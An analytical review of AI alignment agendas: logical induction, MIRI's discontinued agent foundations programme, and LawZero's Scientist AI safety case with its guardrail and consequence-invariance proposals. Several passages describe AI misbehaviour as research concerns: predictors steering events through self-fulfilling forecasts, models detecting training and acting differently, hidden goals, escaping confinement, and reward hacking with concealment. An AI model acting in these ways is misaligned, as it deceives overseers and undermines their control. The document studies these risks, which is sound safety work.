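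A trader is a program that buys and sells at these prices. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, however long it trades, while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit its prices. (A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task, which is a standard definition of "efficient".)

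Suppose the reasoner always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader sells one share for each of 1,000 different digits and collects $300. About 100 of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $200. If it keeps trading on later digits and controls its stakes, its profits grow without limit. The reasoner can avoid this exploitation only if its price approaches 10 cents, assuming no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance.

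The same condition forces the prices of related statements to be consistent. Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 0" at 80 cents and "this program outputs 1" at 70 cents. A trader can sell both shares for $1.50 and pay out at most $1, whatever the program does. If the reasoner repeats the mistake with one program after another, the trader's profits again have no limit. So the two prices must eventually add up to about $1 or less, even for programs too slow for anyone to have run yet.

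The restriction to efficient traders makes this possible. A trader with unlimited computing power could work out every digit of π in advance, so the only safe prices would be $0 and $1. A reasoner that faces only efficient traders can stay uncertain about what it hasn't had time to calculate, as long as it doesn't miss patterns that an efficient program could find.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader and each day searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. They also proved that many of the properties on the old lists follow from the condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, includes among these properties strong trust in the reasoner's own reasoning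 process. A reasoner that uses probabilities can therefore have some of the self-trust that Gödel's theorem rules out for a reasoner that demands proofs.

This was a real test of the mathematics, and researchers had shown that other proposals failed such tests. In 2013, for example, Sawin and Demski showed that no computer could approximate a method that Hutter and others had published that year.

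The theorem's contribution to safety is much less clear. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Practical AI systems don't set their beliefs by running a market among all efficient programs, so applying the theorem to such a system would take a further argument.

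Even a practical logical inductor wouldn't be a safe AI. It has beliefs but no goals, so the theorem doesn't bear on whether an AI's goals are good or whether people could correct them. Reasoning well about mathematics would help a dangerous system as much as a safe one.

The result mainly supports the claim that the agenda's problems were tractable, since five people had partially solved one of them within two years of the 2014 agenda. It is very weak evidence that such theory helps anyone build aligned AI, because the proof would be just as valid if no designer ever found a use for it. In that sense, the claim about method remained untested even after the agenda's best-known success.

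### The 2017 push and the 2024 departure

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to what it later called an "engineering-heavy" set of research directions. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, describing the aim as practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. MIRI kept most of this work private.

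In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Neither of the first two would show that the theory was wrong, and according to MIRI's update many people there, including Soares, still had some hope in it. The project was stopped partly because it was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

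That statement wasn't about agent foundations, which MIRI had continued alongside the 2017 project. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which concerns reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the true one. "Embedded Agency", Garrabrant and Demski's overview of agents that are part of their environment, also received a large update.

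MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024, it announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought the alignment field as a whole was "very unlikely" to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI had given its agent foundations team smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022. According to a footnote in the update, the team stayed the same size and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

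The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" because of rapid progress in AI. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own funding, but decided against both. In the newsletter, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and did not say it had found the team's approach to be wrong.

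A LessWrong reader found the decision odd because MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and a halt is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to work. If agent foundations was only too slow, the reader argued, MIRI should have wanted it to continue during the halt. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, although he thought it good that the work existed. So the leaders thought the agenda was too slow, but they also doubted that it was among the best uses of MIRI's resources, even in a world with more time.

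In another footnote to the January update, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. This view is very pessimistic about feasibility, but it applies to every technical agenda, and it assumes that sufficiently intelligent people could solve the problem.

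MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called the programme "recently discontinued". In a funding update late that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### After MIRI

The researchers still believed in the work after MIRI closed its programme. Demski wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on roughly as before, and he expected to do so. Researchers who leave a project freely may have seen a dead end, but here the sponsors withdrew and the researchers wanted to continue. For an outsider, the departure is therefore mostly evidence of what the sponsors thought.

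The closure still took effort away from the agenda. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to it, and then on grant applications and a job search. He set up a page where readers could pay for his research by monthly subscription. A volunteer looking for a new institution to host the former team commented on MIRI's newsletter that a solution looked likely for most of them, but that they hadn't yet agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

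Other people work on agent foundations too. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, discusses Dovetail, a research group that studies the nature of AI agents through "foundational mathematics research". In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (August 2025), Alex Altair tries to explain what researchers like him do all day. He reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems. He doesn't announce a new theorem in the piece.

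People often ask Altair what experiments he plans to run, but he finds it hard to see how any would be relevant. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have the information they need, since they know how computation and learning algorithms work, but don't yet understand what follows from it. He takes the theory of computation as his example. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do in 1936, before anyone had built a modern one, and physicists have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing in the same way.

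An anonymous commenter, who described himself as an outsider to AI safety, argued that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't. He suggested that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical definition. He also thought that Altair had plenty to experiment on, since humans are intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, as do current AI models. If a theory of agents can't explain anything about either, he saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI.

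A commenter called aysja answered that many of the most important concepts in science, including Turing machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity, came from philosophical and mathematical thinking. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that those theories succeeded only because scientists later tested them by experiment. He wrote that the approach the post describes, which does without experiments altogether, "has indeed failed universally."

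The critic has a good point about a drawback of Altair's position. If no experiment on current systems is relevant, nothing anyone can observe today counts for or against the theory. Altair writes that researchers aren't yet sure which mathematical objects to study. That makes it hard to specify a test and leaves the agenda untested for longer, but it isn't a failed prediction. The critic's evidence comes from the history of other fields, so it bears on how likely the approach is to succeed, and aysja's examples show that this history is less one-sided than he claimed.

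### What each statement claims

The word "failed" appears in only some of these statements, and the statements support different verdicts.

| Statement | Subject | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020: "largely failed" | The project begun in 2017 | Abandoned as the main focus, partly because too slow |
| MIRI, January 2024: progress in time "very unlikely" | All alignment research | Too slow |
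| MIRI, mid-2024: significant results unlikely in time | Agent foundations | Too slow |
| MIRI staff member, 2024: not enough "aggregate hope" | Agent foundations | Unpromising |
| MIRI, September 2024: "recently discontinued" | MIRI's agent foundations programme | Abandoned, by MIRI |
| Anonymous critic of Altair, 2025: "failed universally" | Theory without experiments | Unpromising, though worded more like "refuted" |

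No named person in this record claims that agent foundations has been refuted, and only the anonymous critic comes close to claiming it. Soares and Yudkowsky could have reported a disproof or a fatal flaw if they knew of one, but the reasons they gave were about time and hope.

Summaries sometimes lose these distinctions. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, a machine-written reference page, mentions critics who doubted that anyone could do theoretical work so far ahead of experiments. It calls this challenge to MIRI's "highly theoretical approach" prescient because MIRI later admitted its primary research initiative had "largely failed". But Soares wrote those words about the engineering-heavy project that displaced agent foundations as MIRI's main effort. The page then presents MIRI's history as a warning about theoretical safety research in general. MIRI never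 said that it had tested the theory and found that it failed, but a reader who starts with this page will think it did.

### How thoroughly MIRI tried

There is a serious case that agent foundations was given a fair try. MIRI supported it for eleven years. MIRI's leaders knew both the published and unpublished work, and they had strong reasons to want it to succeed. They still concluded in January 2024 that the field had not made much progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". The researchers who continued the work don't claim to have solved the core problems. Demski wrote in 2024 that confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was still the bottleneck.

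MIRI was also reasonably well funded. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or between $29 million and $36 million in total. However, these figures cover the whole organisation, including the 2017 project, administration and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, and they all come from years after agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main focus. They are therefore very weak evidence of how much MIRI spent on agent foundations.

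A better measure is how many people tried and how much their approaches differed. In a comment under the January 2024 update, a reader estimated that "maybe between 10 to 20" people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, for whom progress looked impossible only because they had the wrong concepts. Those physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, because they were committed to the old picture of space and time.

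The figure is a guess about alignment in general. If it is roughly right, the number of people with original approaches to agent foundations can hardly be higher and is probably lower. The figure doesn't count everyone who helped develop those approaches, so nobody can convert it directly into researcher-years. But it does suggest that the search during those eleven years was small and was done by people likely to get stuck in the same places. The comment's weakness is that its author suspects MIRI of some wrong basic assumptions but doesn't say what they are.

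MIRI's secrecy makes the record harder to judge. Most of its research in 2020 was private by default, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative. The private work may include useful results, or failures that would count against the agenda. Demski thinks secrecy also slowed the research, because private work gets less feedback. If he is right, some of the slowness came from how MIRI organised the work and is weak evidence of how hard the problems are.

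The verdict "too slow" has better support than any of the others, but it depends on a forecast. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how long AI would take to reach a general human level. The median answer was nine years, the mean was 14.6, and one person said 52. The commenter who gave the estimate of 10 to 20 people thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. Someone who accepts MIRI's median and expects the theory to take several more decades has a strong reason to call the agenda too slow, but someone who accepts the commenter's view and the 52-year forecast has little reason to.

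MIRI was also forecasting the progress of a team it hadn't tried to enlarge. A bigger team might not have gone much faster, since the work of finding the right concepts is hard to divide. But MIRI's experience can't show how fast a larger and more varied group would have been.

AI systems might change the estimate as well. The volunteer looking for a new home for the team wanted agent foundations researchers to be ready for a period when AI could assist with the work, and Demski was interested in using current AI to speed up safety research. But Soares and Fallenstein had picked the agenda's original problems partly because they thought people couldn't safely delegate them to machines. Researchers can check a proof that an AI system produces, but they would find it much harder to check whether the system had chosen the right definition of an agent. Altair and his colleagues haven't finished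 that part of the work.

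## Non-agentic AI: rejected by argument before it was built

Critics of non-agentic AI had published their main objections by 2016, long before anyone wrote down a detailed way to train such a system. Agent foundations, by contrast, had years of research before anyone called it a failure. The objections to non-agentic AI are serious, and at least one was a good forecast of what companies would build. But only some of them are about whether it would be safe, and the rest are about whether anyone would use it.

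### From tool AI to Scientist AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He thought MIRI had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He suggested that a very capable AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose and show the user that action and its likely results, without carrying it out. If people could build such a "tool AI", they might avoid much of the danger that worried MIRI.

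Yudkowsky replied a month later that the comparison left out the hard part. Programmers can define a good route, but nobody knows how to define a good plan for curing a disease. To summarise such a plan, a tool has to pick out the few consequences its user would care about from a vast number. A user who can't follow the plan may also approve it when it is dangerous. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would still need much of the theory MIRI was working on.

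Researchers were already discussing a similar idea, oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a tool has to wait for a person to act on its advice, so companies that let their AI act directly will be faster and cheaper. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

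Eric Drexler, an engineer, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including the development of new services. Some services might be agents, but no single agent with long-term goals would need to run the collection.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 and launched the nonprofit LawZero in June to build it. LawZero's research page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting. Bengio's team wants to increase the intelligence while limiting the other two.

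Earlier researchers tried to make oracle AI safe by containing a finished superintelligence, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Scientist AI is instead meant to be trained so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. An argument that a scheming AI would talk its way out of confinement therefore doesn't settle whether this training would produce a schemer. Critics don't always distinguish between the two approaches. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, cites Yudkowsky's writing from over ten years earlier on why tool AI doesn't solve alignment, but doesn't specify which of his arguments apply to the new design.

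### Would anyone use it, and could it compete?

The objection that agents are more useful, and so will win in the market, is a forecast about adoption, and it has held up well. When LawZero launched, OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents they hoped would become virtual employees, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio called the supposed need for agents a false choice, but he has conceded that the leading companies prefer them for their quick profits and lower costs, as Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports.

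LawZero's answer is partly to propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate whether an agent's next action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. The guardrail wouldn't need to replace agents, but in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

The critic argues in the forum post that the best way to do science is to go out and look for information, so an AI that can't do this will always lag behind one that can. The critic also argues that an AI has to act to learn what causes what. Suppose people who take a vitamin are healthier than people who don't. The vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to buy vitamins. More data of the same kind won't show which is true, but a trial in which researchers decide who takes the vitamin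 can.

A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The critic answered that an AI relying on such assumptions would be indexing human knowledge, not doing science. Both overlook that, although someone has to run the vitamin trial, an AI can learn about causes from experiments that other people carried out. Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies and replicated experiments in the training data.

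The practical disadvantage remains, since waiting for people to run experiments takes time. There is little evidence on the other side. *Predicting vs. Acting*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, reports that language models trained to act as assistants became worse at predicting ordinary text. So training for action can harm prediction, but predicting the next word is very different from making discoveries.

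This objection is also mostly about adoption. It would count against the safety method only if no system could predict well enough to be useful without acquiring goals of its own, a much stronger claim that nobody in this exchange demonstrates.

### Would it be safe?

Some critics argue that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user. In the forum post's example, someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it.

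Bengio and colleagues accept the basic point. They write that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and they leave the safety of such systems to later work. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that Scientist AI would end the danger from AI, but it doesn't show that the predictor itself would have hidden goals.

Another objection concerns the predictor itself and doesn't depend on whether the commercial forecast was right. A forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a bank fails because a trusted source said it would. If developers reward an AI whenever its forecasts come true, it can improve its score by giving answers that push people towards the predicted outcome. Such an AI could end up influencing events even though it only answers questions.

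### What the success of agents is evidence for

The commercial success of agents is very weak evidence about whether a predictor trained by LawZero's method would be likely to develop hidden goals. Companies would have built agents either way, because agents sell, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It would be much better evidence if a company had built a Scientist AI and dropped it because it deceived its users.

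The market affects how much good the agenda can do. Suppose a safe predictor would help only if companies adopted it, and the success of agents lowers the chance of adoption from, say, 50% to 10%. The expected benefit falls by four-fifths, even though the predictor is just as likely to be safe. A funder could reasonably call the agenda unpromising on those grounds. The guardrail proposal weakens this argument, because companies could adopt it without giving up agents.

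Misbehavior by AI agents doesn't show that Scientist AI would work, either. In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says the Hugging Face attack made him expect serious trouble sooner. The attack supports his account of the danger, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would behave better.

### Telling "someone said X" from "X is true"

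Bengio and colleagues published their safety case in July 2026. Companies usually train a language model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers that people like. The team thinks both steps can produce "implicit agency", meaning goals that nobody specified. Human text is full of people pursuing goals, protecting themselves and deceiving each other, and a model rewarded for approval may learn to flatter.

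LawZero's proposed replacement is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. A language model given the same sentence would instead compute probabilities for the words that might come next.

Before training, software would sort every item in the data into one of two kinds, a step the team calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven theorems would count as facts. Nearly everything else would be stored as a statement that a given source said something at a given time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would include the true statement that the website said this, but would leave open whether the claim itself is true.

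Training then rewards good explanations of these records. When somebody has claimed X, the system has to consider "X is true" as part of the explanation, along with possibilities such as a motive to lie. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug has a 30% chance of working, and that its manufacturer would say it works with 90% probability if it does and 80% if it doesn't. The manufacturer's claim raises the chance only to about 33%. If an independent laboratory would make the same claim with 90% probability for a working drug and 10% for a useless one, its claim alone would raise the chance from 30% to 79%.

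The ideal answers come from Bayes' rule:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is any context supplied with it, D_n is the set of n training records, and P_0 is the starting probabilities, which favour simpler causal explanations. Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so training pushes the Predictor, Q, towards it. The team calls Q honest to the extent that it approximates P_n and nothing else influences its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are poor.

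The plan depends on facts being the best explanation of what people say. The team argues that they usually will be, because a single fact about a chemical can explain reports by many people in different places. If they aren't, "X is true" could come to mean little more than "people say X", and the Predictor would report common opinion as if it were a finding. The team also hasn't finished an algorithm for sorting the records, and the paper states only what the algorithm must achieve.

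Contextualization answers part of the forum post's criticism. The critic argued that a system trained on human text could learn to play a malicious character. Contextualization treats a villain's speech as a record of what someone said, and the Predictor has to explain the speech instead of continuing it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network would maintain that distinction.

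### Consequence invariance

A system can have accurate beliefs and still try to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who wants to predict his team's results correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true.

Under the proposed protection, consequence invariance, training never rewards or penalises the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Developers can't reward it for a released forecast that came true. Nor can they train several versions, release them all and keep the one that forecasts best, since that version might have succeeded by influencing people. They can record what happened after a release and include it in the data for later training, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

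The Predictor is still allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers. The team treats giving an answer as an intervention, like assigning a patient to a treatment, and trains the Predictor to estimate what would follow. The rule bans rewarding the Predictor for bringing about one result instead of another.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, based on ways of rearranging possible futures that leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right is self-fulfilling, so the Predictor could steer the marker and still be perfectly accurate. To steer it to position +5, the Predictor has to forecast a move right as more likely than a move left at both −3 and +3, since both positions are left of the target. Left and right are mirror images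 in this setup, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives a 70% chance of moving right at −3 has to give 30% at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5.

It could still steer the marker to 0, because mirroring leaves that behaviour unchanged. The team points out this gap and adds that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, which the paper doesn't analyse. Real outcomes may often lack a mirror image. For example, a world where an AI keeps running is very different from one where people switch it off. In such cases the plain rule against rewarding consequences still applies, but the mathematical version may add little.

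### The guardrail and the safety bound

A Predictor with no stake in outcomes would also answer questions about making poison, so separate software, called the scaffold, checks each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if this answer is released and if it is withheld. Suppose those estimates are 30% and 1% (the 1% is invented for illustration). Releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, so the scaffold would return "noprediction" instead.

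The same Predictor produces the answer and judges its risk, so one that consistently underestimated some harm could let dangerous answers through its own guardrail. The team calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They define this increase using the ideal probabilities P_n.

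The central theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose a huge number of randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups by how far their answers are from P_n overall. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C × R, so the overall share can't be higher.

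For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, training has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. If C is a billion, the theorem allows a chance of 100% and gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts a limit on C. They can't directly compute either number, so the safety case depends on their reasons for thinking both are small.

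They think R is small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The team calls the figure illustrative and doesn't assume independence in the theorem, but the example is reassuring almost entirely because of that assumption. A single systematic error, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 misjudgments at once, and the chance might then be closer to 1%. In the paper's appendix, the team allows that dangerous Predictors may no longer be rare if the relevant errors are a common way for networks to be slightly inaccurate.

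The team thinks C is small because consequence invariance means training doesn't systematically select for dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if the features that make a network easy to train also made it underestimate certain harms. The team expects such accidents to be limited but hasn't proved it. A simpler result in the appendix doesn't depend on this argument. It shows that with enough computation, the Predictor approaches P_n and the system becomes as safe as P_n would be behind the same guardrail. However, this result applies to the end of an idealised process, and developers will always have to stop earlier.

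Even P_n might not be safe enough, because small risks accumulate. If each of 500 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 145-fold. The team therefore assumes that the total risk stays within the limit, and says that anyone deploying the system has to check this. The safety case also requires that nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. It does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or interactions between several Predictors.

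### Knowledge that the answers don't reveal

A more basic difficulty is that a network might represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". A system that answers honestly and one that gives whatever answers its trainers would accept can respond identically throughout training, and then differ on a question the trainers can't check.

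Friedl (2026) formalises part of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Friedl proves that training an AI agent only through feedback on its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. Friedl also shows that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly in some circumstances.

The safety case is that dangerous Predictors are improbable, not impossible, so the theorem doesn't refute it. The theorem would refute the stronger claim that training on answers alone guarantees honesty. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, says that the argument offers no absolute guarantee.

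Bengio and colleagues respond to the problem with a second component, the Explainer. It generates intermediate statements in ordinary language that might support an answer, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, which should discourage plausible but irrelevant explanations. The team concedes that a network could still hold beliefs that never appear in words, but argues that a hidden goal would then have to produce a long series of coordinated errors about harm, which the safety bound makes unlikely. The strength of that reply depends on the case for small values of C and R.

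### Proposed experiments and published results

Unlike some theorists of agents, Bengio and colleagues describe present-day experiments that could go against them.

| Central claim | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Facts best explain what people say | Read the Explainer's suggestions, and compare answers about whether X is true with answers about whether people say X |
| The Predictor understands factual questions even where it has mostly seen people's claims | Ask the same thing in paraphrase and translation, and test it on contradictions and on pairs of questions with one small difference |
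| Dangerous Predictors are rare among equally accurate ones (small R) | Train many Predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses |
| Training doesn't make them much more common (small C) | Check whether features that influence training also predict which Predictors are dangerous |
| The method is safer than ordinary training and reasons more accurately | Retrain an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective, and measure both |

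The tests for R could more easily refute the claim that R is small than confirm it. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute it, but a search of a few hundred networks could miss a share of one in a million, which could still be far too high for a system in wide use. Randomly initialised networks also almost never perform as well as trained ones, so researchers can't estimate R for accurate Predictors just by sampling random networks. The team suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics to make that estimate.

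The July paper reports no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's list of papers included one experimental study, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, which tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a chosen sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its internal activations or added random noise to them. They then asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. One model, Qwen3-32B, did better than chance at this without examples, and improved as the disturbance got stronger.

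Developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model that can detect this might be able to identify when it is being trained and behave differently. That is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment would probably have had the same result whether or not Scientist AI works, so it doesn't test the agenda's method. Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Deleu and others as an early implementation of related ideas. That paper used a neural network to approximate probabilities over possible structures linking a set of variables, which is far simpler than judging statements in ordinary language.

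Judging by LawZero's published work, all five claims in the table therefore remained untested as of late 2026. The list is incomplete, since it omits the July paper, and LawZero may have unpublished results. Bengio had already said in January that he was convinced people could build AI without hidden goals. His confidence may rest on private work or on the theoretical argument, but outsiders can examine only the argument.

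LawZero now has far more money to run the tests. It started with about $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, though *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counted only 1 to 10 full-time equivalents on Scientist AI. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) plans to spend on researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for training at full scale. The two governments committed the money before LawZero had published such a demonstration.

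Supporters, like critics, can overstate an untested agenda. In LawZero's announcement, the German minister Karsten Wildberger described the aim as "inherently safe" AI that works purely on the basis of facts. The July paper, however, makes a conditional argument about one kind of risk, and most of the proposed training data would be records of what people said.

In the November interview, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing so quickly. It now wants to show that its training method doesn't lead almost systematically to reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide the cheating. Researchers could test this by giving LawZero's system and a conventionally trained one the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, and counting how often each cheats. If LawZero's system cheated just as often, that would be the first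 direct experimental evidence against its method.

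## How researchers and papers are spread across agendas

LawZero had published no test of Scientist AI by late 2026, probably in part because very few people were working on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the Arb team, has the best public estimates of how many people work on each agenda. It covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. The team doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition, and one member wrote that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year.

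They give sizes in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. Under each agenda they also list "some outputs", mostly papers and blog posts from that year.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust the behaviour of current models | Over 500 | 18, for changes made during training |
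| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split a network's activity into readable parts, often with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Natural abstractions | Seek a theory of how a system forms concepts and how to translate them | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Study how a system could rewrite itself and keep its goals | 1–10 | 4 |
| Scientist AI | Design a capable predictor without goals | 1–10 | 2 |
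| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | Clarify concepts such as agency and optimisation | No estimate | 10 |

By these estimates, at least 50 times as many people adjust current models as work on Scientist AI. Theorists of agents look especially scarce because the reviewers divided them among four rows: natural abstractions, tiling agents, the learning-theoretic agenda and agent foundations. The three rows with estimates total 5 to 23 FTEs, and all four together have 30 outputs, nearly as many as reverse engineering. But the numbers would be small however the reviewers had grouped the agendas. Of the review's nine theoretical agendas, the eight with estimates total 14 to 73 FTEs, fewer than reverse engineering alone.

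If these rough estimates of size are right, reverse engineering receives 200 researcher-years of work in one to two years, while the learning-theoretic agenda would take about 67 years to receive as much. If neither had produced anything useful by 2030, that would be much stronger evidence against reverse engineering than against the learning-theoretic agenda.

### Conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted papers rather than researchers to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. None of the safety papers named those communities in their abstracts. The same data also show what the safety papers were about.

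Silva's count covers every main-track paper accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, except for 54 without a usable abstract. That left 69,290 papers. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A closely related model then kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal and gave each one a primary subject.

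| Primary subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, combined | 28 | 1.3% |
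| Everything else | 81 | 3.7% |

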